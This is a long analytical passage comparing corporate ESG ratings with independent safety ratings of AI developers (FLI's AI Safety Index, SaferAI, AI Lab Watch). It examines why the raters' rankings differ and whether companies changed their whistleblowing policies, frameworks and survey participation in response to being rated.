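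The concerns KLD listed summarized companies' past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and commit slightly more violations. The strengths KLD listed didn't accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD gave credit for recycling and pollution-prevention programs, for example, which a company can run while still polluting heavily.

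Chatterji and colleagues found that KLD wasn't making the best use of public data, so a rating based on public information could be more accurate than KLD's. KLD's record also suggests that evidence of past harm predicts a company's future conduct better than evidence of good programs does.

### What companies did after KLD rated them

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that KLD had rated on the environment. They expected a poor rating to prompt a company to improve, especially if it could do so cheaply or had more to gain. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others did. Most of the difference came from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could improve more cheaply.

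A company that gets a poor rating after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway, which could explain some of the improvement. But it doesn't easily explain why companies in highly regulated industries improved more. The result is good evidence that poor ratings can change what companies do, though mainly when companies already have other reasons to act.

Ratings may also affect a company through its competitors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that companies rated by KLD cut their pollution more when KLD also rated more of their peers. Executives may care more about a score when they can compare it with their rivals' scores, so a rater that covers a whole industry may achieve more than one that covers only a few companies.

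Good ratings sometimes made companies perform worse. Two professors at Brigham Young University studied 379 companies from the 1990s, when such ratings were new. Companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD gave them high marks for philanthropy, according to the university's business school (BYU Marriott, 2022). The professors wrote in their own summary that they had not expected favorable ratings to have this effect (*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

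They attribute this to corporate philanthropy being more controversial at the time. A high mark could draw the attention of shareholders who thought the company was giving away their money. The finding undermines the assumption that every company wants a high score. A company may prefer a mediocre one if the people it depends on disapprove of what the rater rewards. But companies may behave differently now that many more investors say they care about ESG, and charitable giving is easier to cut than most safety measures.

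### Reactivity

People who know they are being measured often change their behaviour to suit the measure. Sociologists call this reactivity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes how it works, based on a study of American law schools and their *U.S. News & World Report* rankings.

One of the two main mechanisms they identified is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine based a large part of each school's score on surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Few respondents knew much about most of the schools, so they could fall back on the previous year's ranking. A school that had dropped in the ranking could then lose reputation and drop further.

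The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Rankings put a school that trained public defenders and one that trained corporate lawyers on a single list. Tiny differences in score could put schools several places apart, and applicants, donors and university presidents treated those differences as meaningful.

Law schools responded by moving money towards whatever raised their rank. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores, leaving less for those with greater financial need, and sent brochures to people who might answer the reputation survey. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programs, whose scores the magazine didn't count at the time. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs to report higher employment rates.

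These tactics raised the numbers without improving legal education. But reactivity can also do good, as when a factory cuts its emissions because of a poor rating. The effect depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score is also a real improvement. It often is for an emissions figure that someone else can verify, but a law school can raise its score in a reputation survey more easily by sending out a brochure than by improving its teaching.

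### Two indices in the public interest

Some nonprofits rate companies for the public rather than for paying investors. Ranking Digital Rights and the Access to Medicine Index are two of the best-established ratings of this kind, and each has covered the same industries for years.

Ranking Digital Rights published its first index in 2015, when it was part of the Washington think tank New America. It scores large internet and telecommunications companies on how their published policies treat users' privacy and freedom of expression. Foundations have provided much of its funding, and it doesn't take money from the companies it ranks. Its researchers send each company preliminary results and invite corrections, but give credit only for public information.

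This rule lets anyone check a score, but it also lets a company raise its score by publishing a policy. Many companies did disclose more over successive editions, but even Twitter, which came first in 2020, earned only a little over half of the available points. Twitter came first again in the spring of 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October and laid off its human rights team within days. The index had described Twitter's policies accurately, but those policies depended on owners and staff who could change quickly.

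The Access to Medicine Index assesses what 20 of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies do to get their products to people in low- and middle-income countries. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, has published it roughly every two years since 2008. The foundation takes no money from the industry, and its main funders have included the Gates Foundation and the British and Dutch governments. Companies answer detailed questionnaires, sometimes with information they haven't published, so the foundation can see more than Ranking Digital Rights can, but outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

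Its audience includes investors, more than a hundred of whom have signed a statement supporting its work. Companies can also compete for rank. GSK came first in every edition until 2024, when Novartis overtook it. Over the index's first decade, the foundation reported increases in research on diseases that mainly affect poorer countries and in planning for how patients there would get new medicines. But in 2018, five of the 20 companies were doing most of the research that the foundation considered most urgent.

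It is hard to tell how much of this progress the index caused. Governments and charities were paying for some of the same research, and there is no good comparison group because the index covers most of the largest companies in the industry. Chatterji and Toffel, by contrast, could compare companies that had received different ratings, using a measure of pollution that didn't come from the rater. For both public-interest indices, much of the evidence of improvement comes from the index's own scores, which companies have a reason to raise.

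### When raters sell advice

Who pays for a rating can influence it. Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, so they can shop around for the rater most likely to be generous. Investors paid for the six ESG ratings that Berg and colleagues studied, which avoids that problem. But some companies pay for their own ESG ratings, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), and an earlier study for the European Commission found conflicts of interest in the ESG ratings market.

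A rater also has a conflict of interest if it sells advice to a company it rates. It then has a reason to reward clients who follow its advice, and to keep its criteria complicated enough that companies need help with them. The regulation requires raters to offer consulting through a separate legal entity. As an example of such consulting, ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, cites advice on disclosures, targets or strategy that helps clients improve their ESG ratings. Tax and accounting advice is too remote from the ratings for this conflict to require separation.

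Separation stops the same firm from both advising and rating a company, but the adviser and the rater may still belong to one corporate group and share an interest in keeping the client. The regulation therefore also bars employees from working on a rating if a financial, personal or business relationship compromises their independence.

### The European rules and their status

The EU's regulation is one of the first laws to govern ESG raters. Raters must publish their methods and main assumptions and disclose the limits of their information. The EU prefers separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and a rater that combines them must disclose the weight of each. A company can ask for the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but must have no influence over the method or the result.

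The EU's rules for ESG raters have applied since July 2, 2026. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, existing medium-sized and large raters had to notify ESMA by August 2 and apply for authorization by November 2. Those that have notified ESMA can continue operating until it decides on their applications. Small raters can use a lighter regime for three years. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026), the EU published more detailed requirements in late July on disclosure and on separating ratings from other business. It is too early to tell whether the rules have improved the ratings.

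Britain is following more slowly. Its financial regulator published final rules on November 3, 2026, and ESG raters will need authorization from June 29, 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

The EU's rules on ESG ratings exempt nonprofits, academics and journalists who publish their ratings free of charge for non-commercial purposes. The EU asks nonprofits to follow the transparency requirements where they can, and they lose the exemption if they charge companies to be rated or readers to see the results. An index like Ranking Digital Rights can therefore operate without authorization, and so could a free scorecard of AI companies, even if a regulator considered it an ESG rating.

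The EU's law on ESG ratings won't make raters agree. The EU chose not to prescribe their methods because it wants them to compete and to serve users with different needs. The law should make it easier to see why two ratings differ, particularly when they differ in scope or weighting. Differences in measurement will be harder to trace because raters don't have to reveal sensitive business information.

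### When ratings changed companies

Ratings have worked best when a company depended on people who cared about the result. Investors can be those people, but only if they want what the rater measures. Shareholder pressure may explain both why some companies cleaned up after a poor environmental rating and why others gave less to charity after a good rating for philanthropy. Thousands of investors have since promised to consider ESG information, but that promise puts little pressure on a company unless they are willing to sell its shares or vote against its directors.

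It also helped that raters and researchers had comparable data on companies, because American law has required many factories to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. Berg and colleagues recommend common disclosure rules for companies and a shared set of categories so that users can compare raters' results.

The data behind ratings can be standardized without standardizing the ratings themselves. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They find that existing scores contain useful information even though raters disagree, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. But if raters remain free to differ, companies will continue to get mixed signals about what to improve.

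The threat of regulation probably also made poor ratings more effective, since a company in a highly regulated industry had reason to worry that a bad environmental score would bring closer inspections or stricter rules. Chatterji and Toffel's results fit this explanation, though companies in those industries may also have had more staff who knew how to cut pollution. Cost mattered even under strong pressure, because a company that could improve its score by changing a solvent had much more reason to respond than one that had to rebuild a plant.

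## Where the ratings agree and why they differ

In July 2025, three raters had recent scores for the same five companies. The table shows each company's rank among the five, with its score in brackets.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.64) | 1 (35%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.10) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (1.76) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) |
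| xAI | 4 (1.23) | 5 (18%) | 5 (3%) |
| Meta | 5 (1.06) | 3 (22%) | 4 (5%) |

The three raters agreed on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs of companies. They all put Anthropic above the other four companies, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. On the remaining three pairs, only SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind, only the Future of Life Institute put xAI above Meta, and only AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind above OpenAI.

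### How much five companies can prove

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical. To compare the AI Safety Index with SaferAI's ratings, we take the difference between each company's two ranks and square it. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute 0, Google DeepMind and xAI 1 each, and Meta 4, for a sum of 6. With five companies, the formula is:

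1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.70

The correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is also 0.70, and between the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch it is 0.80.

These figures look better than the average of 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found for ESG raters, but that study compared 924 companies and these figures cover only five. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. A rater that chose an order at random would have a 12% chance (14 of the 120) of reaching a correlation of at least 0.70 with another rater, and a 7% chance (8 of the 120) of at least 0.80.

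Much of the agreement also depends on Anthropic. Without it, the two correlations of 0.70 fall to 0.40 and the one of 0.80 falls to 0.60. Adding DeepSeek, which the institute and AI Lab Watch both rated below all five companies, raises their correlation from 0.80 to 0.89.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. SaferAI rated Meta and Google DeepMind about the same, with Meta two percentage points higher. AI Lab Watch scored Meta 16 points below Google DeepMind, which it rated as a leader, and judged that Meta was doing almost nothing.

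Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI changed its order of the five companies in its next edition. The institute still ranked xAI just above Meta in Winter 2025, and SaferAI's December 2025 study still ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind. In the institute's Summer 2026 index, Meta overtook xAI, which raised the index's correlation with both SaferAI's December ranking and AI Lab Watch's July 2025 ranking to 0.90. But the three rankings use evidence from different dates, up to a year apart, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the raters now judge companies more similarly.

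### Meta and Google DeepMind

The raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, while the other two also consider research, system cards and other evidence.

In the Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind and Meta 1.5 each for their frameworks. Google DeepMind's overall lead of 0.70 points therefore came from the other five domains. Nearly half of it came from information sharing, where Google DeepMind scored 3.0 and Meta 1.0.

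On AI Lab Watch, about 7.6 points of the 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta came from risk assessment, which covers the tests for dangerous capabilities that companies report in system cards. Google DeepMind scored 29% in this category and Meta scored 1%. Safety research accounted for another 3.9 points, about half as much.

After SaferAI limited its ratings to frameworks in 2025, Meta moved above Google DeepMind. In October 2024, when SaferAI still counted system cards and research papers, it rated Google DeepMind above Meta, as Chow reported. Its full order then was Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. This was the same as AI Lab Watch's order in July 2025 and had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

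Besides the change in scope, SaferAI had revised its criteria and Meta had published its first framework in the meantime. But the result is what we would expect if Google DeepMind's advantage lay mainly outside its framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other because they measure different things, which is largely right for this pair.

### Meta and xAI

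On AI Lab Watch, the order of Meta and xAI depended entirely on the category weights. Their published scores were identical in five of the seven categories. In the other two, Meta scored 28% for boosting safety research and zero for sharing information about risks, and xAI's scores were the reverse.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Points with research at 14% and information sharing at 8% | 28 × 0.14 = 3.9 | 28 × 0.08 = 2.2 |
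| Points with the two weights swapped | 28 × 0.08 = 2.2 | 28 × 0.14 = 3.9 |

Meta came fourth because Stein-Perlman considered research more important than information sharing. If a reader who thinks the opposite swapped the two weights but kept Stein-Perlman's marks, xAI would come fourth instead.

The institute's panel put xAI ahead of Meta because of governance and information sharing. Elon Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Meta had lobbied against AI safety rules. Reviewers also credited xAI for publishing its system prompts and answering the institute's survey, and marked Meta down because its leaders played down extreme risks. SaferAI does not consider any of these factors in its ratings.

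Information sharing also decided xAI's place above Meta. Without that domain, Meta would have led by 1.07 to 1.02, even though the panel gave xAI a much higher score for governance. In risk assessment, Meta scored 1.0 and xAI zero. Whether xAI belongs above Meta therefore depends on whether being open about a product can make up for publishing no tests of its dangers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

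AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind about four points above OpenAI. Research contributed 2.7 points to this lead, planning 1.6 and preparation for scheming models 1.3. OpenAI narrowed the gap by sharing more information about risks.

The institute's panel also scored Google DeepMind slightly higher than OpenAI for existential safety, by 0.77 to 0.67, and one reviewer observed that OpenAI had lost most of its researchers in this area. But existential safety is only a sixth of the index, and OpenAI led in four of the other five domains. AI Lab Watch gives 41% of its weight to research, planning and scheming, the subjects closest to existential safety.

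The raters also measured openness differently, so categories with nearly the same name produced different results. AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing risk information, while the institute's panel gave both companies 3.0 for information sharing. The panel's evidence also covered whether companies had published system prompts, described how their models should behave, or reported to a G7 scheme.

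### When two raters grade the same frameworks

The index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence but has its own reviewers. If raters disagreed only because their scopes differed, its ratings would agree with SaferAI's.

For its Summer 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers SaferAI's scores from June 24 and a list of the framework versions they covered, including version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's, version 1.1 of Meta's and the draft of xAI's. SaferAI and the reviewers were therefore grading the same versions. SaferAI's scores for these three companies clearly differed, but the reviewers gave them identical scores.

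| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 19% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 16% | 15% | 23% |
| SaferAI's total | 22% | 26% | 19% |
| Average of treatment and governance only | 19.5% | 17% | 20.5% |
| Panel's score, out of 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The institute attributes the difference to how the reviewers weighted each part. One reviewer emphasized treatment and governance, arguing that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. Counting only those two parts reverses SaferAI's order, putting xAI first and Meta last.

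Weights could even explain the exact tie. If identification counted for 5%, analysis for 21%, treatment for 38% and governance for 36%, all three companies would score just under 22%, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still be well ahead. The institute's explanation is therefore possible, but outsiders can't confirm it, because reviewers' individual grades are confidential and reviewers didn't have to use numerical weights.

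The panel also used a different standard from SaferAI, which scores how fully a framework describes good practice. The institute's reviewers graded how confident they were that the framework would prevent catastrophic risks, with a D for a "low degree of confidence". A reviewer could accept that Meta described its threat scenarios better than Google DeepMind did and still have little confidence in either company's framework.

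The Winter 2025 edition is a harder test of the weighting explanation. This time the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers descriptions of the frameworks, organised under SaferAI's headings, instead of SaferAI's scores. Its evidence sheet lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, version 1.1 of Meta's and xAI's August 2025 text. SaferAI's December study covers the same versions, although Meta had once changed version 1.1 without renumbering it. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta a D+, whereas SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind.

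Doubling the weight SaferAI gives to treatment would reverse that order, putting Google DeepMind ahead of Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. But the panel also graded Google DeepMind much closer to OpenAI than to Meta. No weighting of SaferAI's four parts can reproduce that, because Google DeepMind trails OpenAI by at least seven points in every part and leads Meta only in treatment, by seven points. The reviewers must have read the evidence differently, valued details within the four parts differently, or used a scale on which small differences counted for more.

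SaferAI gave Google DeepMind zero for looking for unknown risks before a release. According to the evidence sheet, however, the company's early-warning tests also serve to detect novel risks, and the company has promised to keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk. A reviewer relying on that description could reasonably have given the company some credit. Disagreements about measurement, like this one, accounted for most of the differences between ESG raters.

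SaferAI's marks also changed for reasons other than a new version of a company's framework. In June 2025, Meta scored 69% for risk modelling, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, and 90% for its policy on halting development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). By December these marks were 41% and 50%, though Meta's framework had the same version number. Meta's total fell from 26% to 21%, a bigger change than its June lead over Google DeepMind, which shrank from about four percentage points to less than one.

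The Summer 2026 grades can't extend this test, because companies had replaced several frameworks by then. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, but it had access to Meta's new framework, while SaferAI's December study covers the old one.

### Choices behind a score

Each rater also made choices that affect the scores before anyone looks at a company.

| Choice | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
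|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Absolute, with a grading scale for each domain | Absolute, based on practice in other high-risk industries | Absolute, based on a list of what companies should do |
| Missing information | Each reviewer decides how to treat it | Zero for a missing commitment; no rating without a framework | Little or no credit |
| Weights | Equal for domains; reviewers choose within each domain | Fixed and published | Fixed and published |
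| Who gives the marks | Panel of experts | Small team with a checklist of 65 criteria | One person with a checklist |
| Evidence | Public sources and a company survey | Published frameworks | Public sources |
| Date of evidence in mid-2025 | Up to June 24 | Updated continuously | Up to July 13 |

**Absolute or relative standard.** All three raters use absolute standards, so every company can score badly, and none gave Anthropic a high score. On a relative scale, with Anthropic's score as 100%, Meta would get 63% from SaferAI, 40% from the institute and less than 20% from AI Lab Watch. This would show how far Meta is behind, but it would also make Anthropic look excellent for beating weak competitors. The low absolute scores can't be compared between raters, because SaferAI's 35% and AI Lab Watch's 27% are based on different criteria.

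**Missing information.** Raters have to decide whether to lower a company's score when it doesn't disclose whether it follows a practice. Stelling and colleagues mark a company down for practices missing from its framework, arguing that companies ought to document them publicly.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have to grade every company, and they have changed how they treat missing frameworks. In Summer 2025 Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored zero in the frameworks domain because they had none. A year later Z.ai still had no framework but got a D-, which the institute says was because reviewers gave some credit for its dedicated safety team. DeepSeek still got an F. Giving that credit is reasonable only if the domain measures a company's preparations rather than its written commitments.

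**Fixed or discretionary weights.** Fixed weights let readers recalculate a score, as with Meta and xAI on AI Lab Watch. But they apply even where they make little sense, such as when a company has detailed oversight of a policy that would allow almost anything. A reviewer free to choose the weights can adjust for such cases, but readers then can't tell whether two companies got different grades because they acted differently or because the reviewer emphasized different evidence for each.

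A panel can judge whether a company's measures are convincing as a whole, and averaging its grades reduces the effect of any one person's opinion. A mark on a checklist is easier to contest. Google DeepMind could answer SaferAI's zero for unknown risks by pointing to a sentence in its framework, but Meta would find it much harder to dispute a D+ that combines several confidential grades.

**Survey or public evidence.** A survey can reveal practices that a company has never published, but it favors companies that choose to answer. Of the five companies, only OpenAI and xAI answered in Summer 2025, and both got credit for doing so in the information-sharing domain. Anthropic still had the highest score in that domain without answering. The survey mattered more for xAI, whose lead over Meta was only 0.17 points.

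Ratings can differ because they use evidence from different dates. The panel finished grading on July 9, 2025, too early to consider xAI's release of Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues later cited that release as a broken commitment because xAI had promised to share test results but published no model card with the model.

xAI also replaced its draft framework that August. Between June and December, SaferAI raised its score for risk identification from 5% to 22% and cut its score for risk treatment from 18% to 5%. xAI's total fell by only three points, so someone comparing just the totals would miss how much the framework had changed.

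### Shared evidence

Agreement between raters is not always independent confirmation, because one rater may use another's work. In Summer 2025 the institute imported SaferAI's scores for the frameworks domain, which is a sixth of the index. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of the four indicators in the existential safety domain. If reviewers weighted those four indicators equally, about a fifth of the total score depended partly on material from the other two raters.

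Reviewers could see that SaferAI had ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second before they gave the same ranking for frameworks, so their agreement does little to confirm it. For the next edition, the institute stopped supplying SaferAI's scores but kept SaferAI's indicators. In Summer 2026, SaferAI also provided its underlying evidence, while the panel did all the scoring. Both ratings could therefore miss any important practice that SaferAI's indicators leave out.

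This borrowing didn't produce the overall agreement in mid-2025. If we remove both domains from the index and average the remaining four, the scores are 3.18 for Anthropic, 2.48 for OpenAI, 2.08 for Google DeepMind, 1.41 for xAI and 1.13 for Meta. The order is the same, so the correlations with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch don't change.

All three raters also rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and this dependence is harder to remove. If a system card exaggerates how thoroughly a company tested its model, the institute and AI Lab Watch can both give the company too much credit, and averaging their scores wouldn't correct the error.

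The raters may also agree because they all reward openness. Stanford researchers' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure, ranks the five companies in the same order as AI Lab Watch. Companies that take safety more seriously may also disclose more, which would produce the same ranking. The rankings alone don't show which explanation is right.

Even Anthropic's first place depends on what a rater counts. In the Stanford-led study of White House pledges, Anthropic came second to OpenAI by one indicator out of 30.

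## How developers have responded to being rated

Raters depend on companies for much of their evidence, so one way to see how companies respond to being rated is to check which ones answer raters' questions.

### Who answers the survey

The Future of Life Institute has sent companies a survey for every edition of its AI Safety Index.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
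|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Sent links | No | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links | No | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Sent links | No | No | Answered |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
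| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

Six companies have appeared in every edition. Two of them answered the first survey, three answered the second, and five answered each of the last two. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only emailed links to public documents, and OpenAI refused to provide anything.

The institute has sometimes overstated this progress. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part "for the first time", but three of them had answered before. In July 2026 the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, correctly told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, but the share had fallen from five of eight to five of nine. Meta answered for the first time, xAI stopped answering, and Mistral, new to the index, didn't respond. xAI's score had barely changed in the previous edition, so a sudden bad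 grade doesn't explain its withdrawal.

Some of the responses that the Future of Life Institute published in 2024 contained very little information. When asked about internal bodies that review releases, xAI answered "Not E's style". A respondent called Dan answered a question about internal audit by describing going to "various random meetings". Zhipu AI answered several questions with "Not convenient to disclose".

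Companies have an incentive to answer the survey. In 2024, the institute lowered a company's grade by one step if the company didn't engage with the survey, and it has since made participation one of the index's indicators. Answering can also earn a company credit for practices that reviewers wouldn't otherwise know about. It is therefore evidence that a company cares about its grade, but not that the company has become safer.

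### What companies say about poor grades

Companies often reply to a poor grade by describing their safety work in general terms. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI told The Independent that it was working with independent experts to build safeguards and test its models. xAI's reply, apparently automatic, was "Legacy media lies". In these statements, none of the companies disputed a specific mark.

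Google DeepMind made a more specific complaint in July 2025, after Meta overtook it in SaferAI's ratings. Semafor reported that the company said SaferAI hadn't considered all of its safety efforts. This was correct, because SaferAI had stopped counting anything outside the frameworks. But the complaint doesn't address SaferAI's criticism of the company's framework.

Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalized open models. Business customers can adapt Mistral's models and add their own safety controls, and outsiders can examine the models. Mistral had some grounds for this complaint, since the index's reviewers had criticized Meta for releasing its model weights. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework, because Meta had published one while it was still releasing open models.

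Companies engage with the details more when a rater shows them a draft than when they are defending their reputation after publication, because objections to a draft can change the result. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, companies' corrections raised scores.

### Did the ratings cause the changes?

A company that does what a rater asked may have had other reasons for doing it. The table below covers six cases in which a rater may have influenced a company. The evidence of influence is strong if the request came before the change and nothing else explains the change well. It is suggestive if the request came first but other pressures were also present, and weak if those pressures explain the change at least as well as the request does.

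| Change | Date | Had a rater asked for it? | Other possible causes | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures for the Transparency Index | By May 2024 | Yes, directly | Few | Strong |
| OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy | October 2024 | The institute had published no grades yet | Press and staff pressure | Very weak |
| xAI published a full framework | August 2025 | Yes | Seoul commitments, EU Code of Practice | Weak |
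| Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy | By January 2026 | Yes | A separate campaign, SB 53 | Suggestive |
| OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy | January 2026 | Yes | SB 53, EU law, a revision already under way | Weak |
| Meta published a fuller framework | April 2026 | Yes, in general terms | SB 53, EU rules, new leadership | Weak |

### Disclosures made on request

The Transparency Index's second round is the clearest case of developers responding to a rating. Fourteen companies disclosed previously unpublished information because the researchers asked for it. They were probably not all about to publish it anyway.

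The institute's survey has a similar effect on a smaller scale. In answers reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said their policies weren't public. But Anthropic told the institute whom its policy covered and how it protected people who reported concerns, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The institute publishes the survey responses, so those details became public.

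Disclosures like these don't make the safeguards stronger, and they depend on companies continuing to cooperate. Only half as many companies wrote reports for the Transparency Index's third round as for its second.

### Whistleblowing policies

The AI Safety Index can't be credited with OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. In May 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI drew criticism for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. In June, current and former employees called for stronger protection in an open letter, reported in The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders said OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators.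 OpenAI denied this.

OpenAI published the policy that October, two months before the first AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in the index's July 2025 edition that OpenAI had acted only after media reports. Yet its press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, listed the policy among the reasons OpenAI had risen in the rankings "since then" (December 2024).

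The institute then asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their own policies, as OpenAI had. By late January 2026, only Anthropic had published one, and it covered breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The initiative, known as AIWI, is a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies.

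AIWI was running its own campaign for companies to publish their policies. California had also passed SB 53, which strengthened protection for whistleblowers. AIWI's list of duties under the law includes annual notices to employees and quarterly reports to directors, but not publishing the policy. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that Anthropic seemed to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal.

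The institute and AIWI were pressing the other three companies too, so outside requests alone weren't enough. Those requests may have had more effect at Anthropic because it was already more willing to publish. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Tegmark had cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of progress. Google DeepMind had described the policy in its survey answers but still hadn't published it.

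OpenAI's policy revision of January 2026 may be a better example of influence. AIWI had assessed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI then replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. In AIWI's preliminary view, the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. For example, the company now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days.

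But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived. AIWI based its assessment partly on published standards and the EU's whistleblowing law, which applies to OpenAI, so the company's lawyers could have reached many of the same conclusions. SB 53 had also taken effect on January 1, and OpenAI refers to it in the new policy. SB 53 doesn't fully explain the revision, though, since AIWI found that OpenAI had left out several commitments the law requires, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers during an investigation.

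OpenAI (2026) announced the revision without citing any rater as a reason. Companies have little reason to credit their critics, so raters may still have influenced it. The gaps AIWI identified that remain include whether investigations are independent and whether employees can legally enforce OpenAI's promises. Closing these gaps would limit management's power more than a deadline for replying to a report does.

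### xAI's and Meta's frameworks

xAI was planning a framework before the institute graded it. In its 2024 survey answers, it said it would specify its risk tolerance in an "upcoming" policy. It released a draft in February 2025, on the day of the Seoul deadline, so its promise there is enough to explain the draft.

It is harder to tell whether ratings prompted xAI to publish the full version. On July 17, 2025, the institute told xAI to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and xAI published the new text about five weeks later. SB 53 wasn't yet law, but xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework. If xAI wanted better ratings, it had limited success, because SaferAI scored the new version lower overall than the draft.

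Meta's changes in 2026 match the Future of Life Institute's requests more closely. In December 2025 the institute had asked Meta to test its models more thoroughly, publish more about the results, strengthen internal oversight and answer the survey. By July 2026, Meta had published a fuller framework and a long safety report on its new model, and answered the survey. Reviewers still found that Meta's board had no power over releases.

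SB 53 is the more likely cause of the new documents, since it now requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta's change of leadership is another possible reason. No law required Meta to answer the institute's survey, so Meta's participation is better evidence of the index's influence than Meta's framework is.

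Raters cover nearly all leading AI developers, so it is hard to find a similar unrated company for comparison.

### Weaker commitments despite the grades

While they were being rated, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause development. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that ratings influence developers.

Reviewers criticized this retreat in their comments, but it had little visible effect on the companies' grades. Anthropic's overall score hardly moved, and its grade for safety frameworks rose. Meta's overall score rose even though it had replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models.

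The ratings were not enough to stop companies from weakening their commitments. Companies might have weakened them further without the ratings, but there is no way to observe that directly.

The institute has also had to repeat its most demanding requests. In July 2025 it asked every company to publish a concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A year later, reviewers still found no adequate plan. Companies have been more willing to answer questions and publish documents than to accept new limits on what they can build or release.

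### Subpoenas and a legal threat

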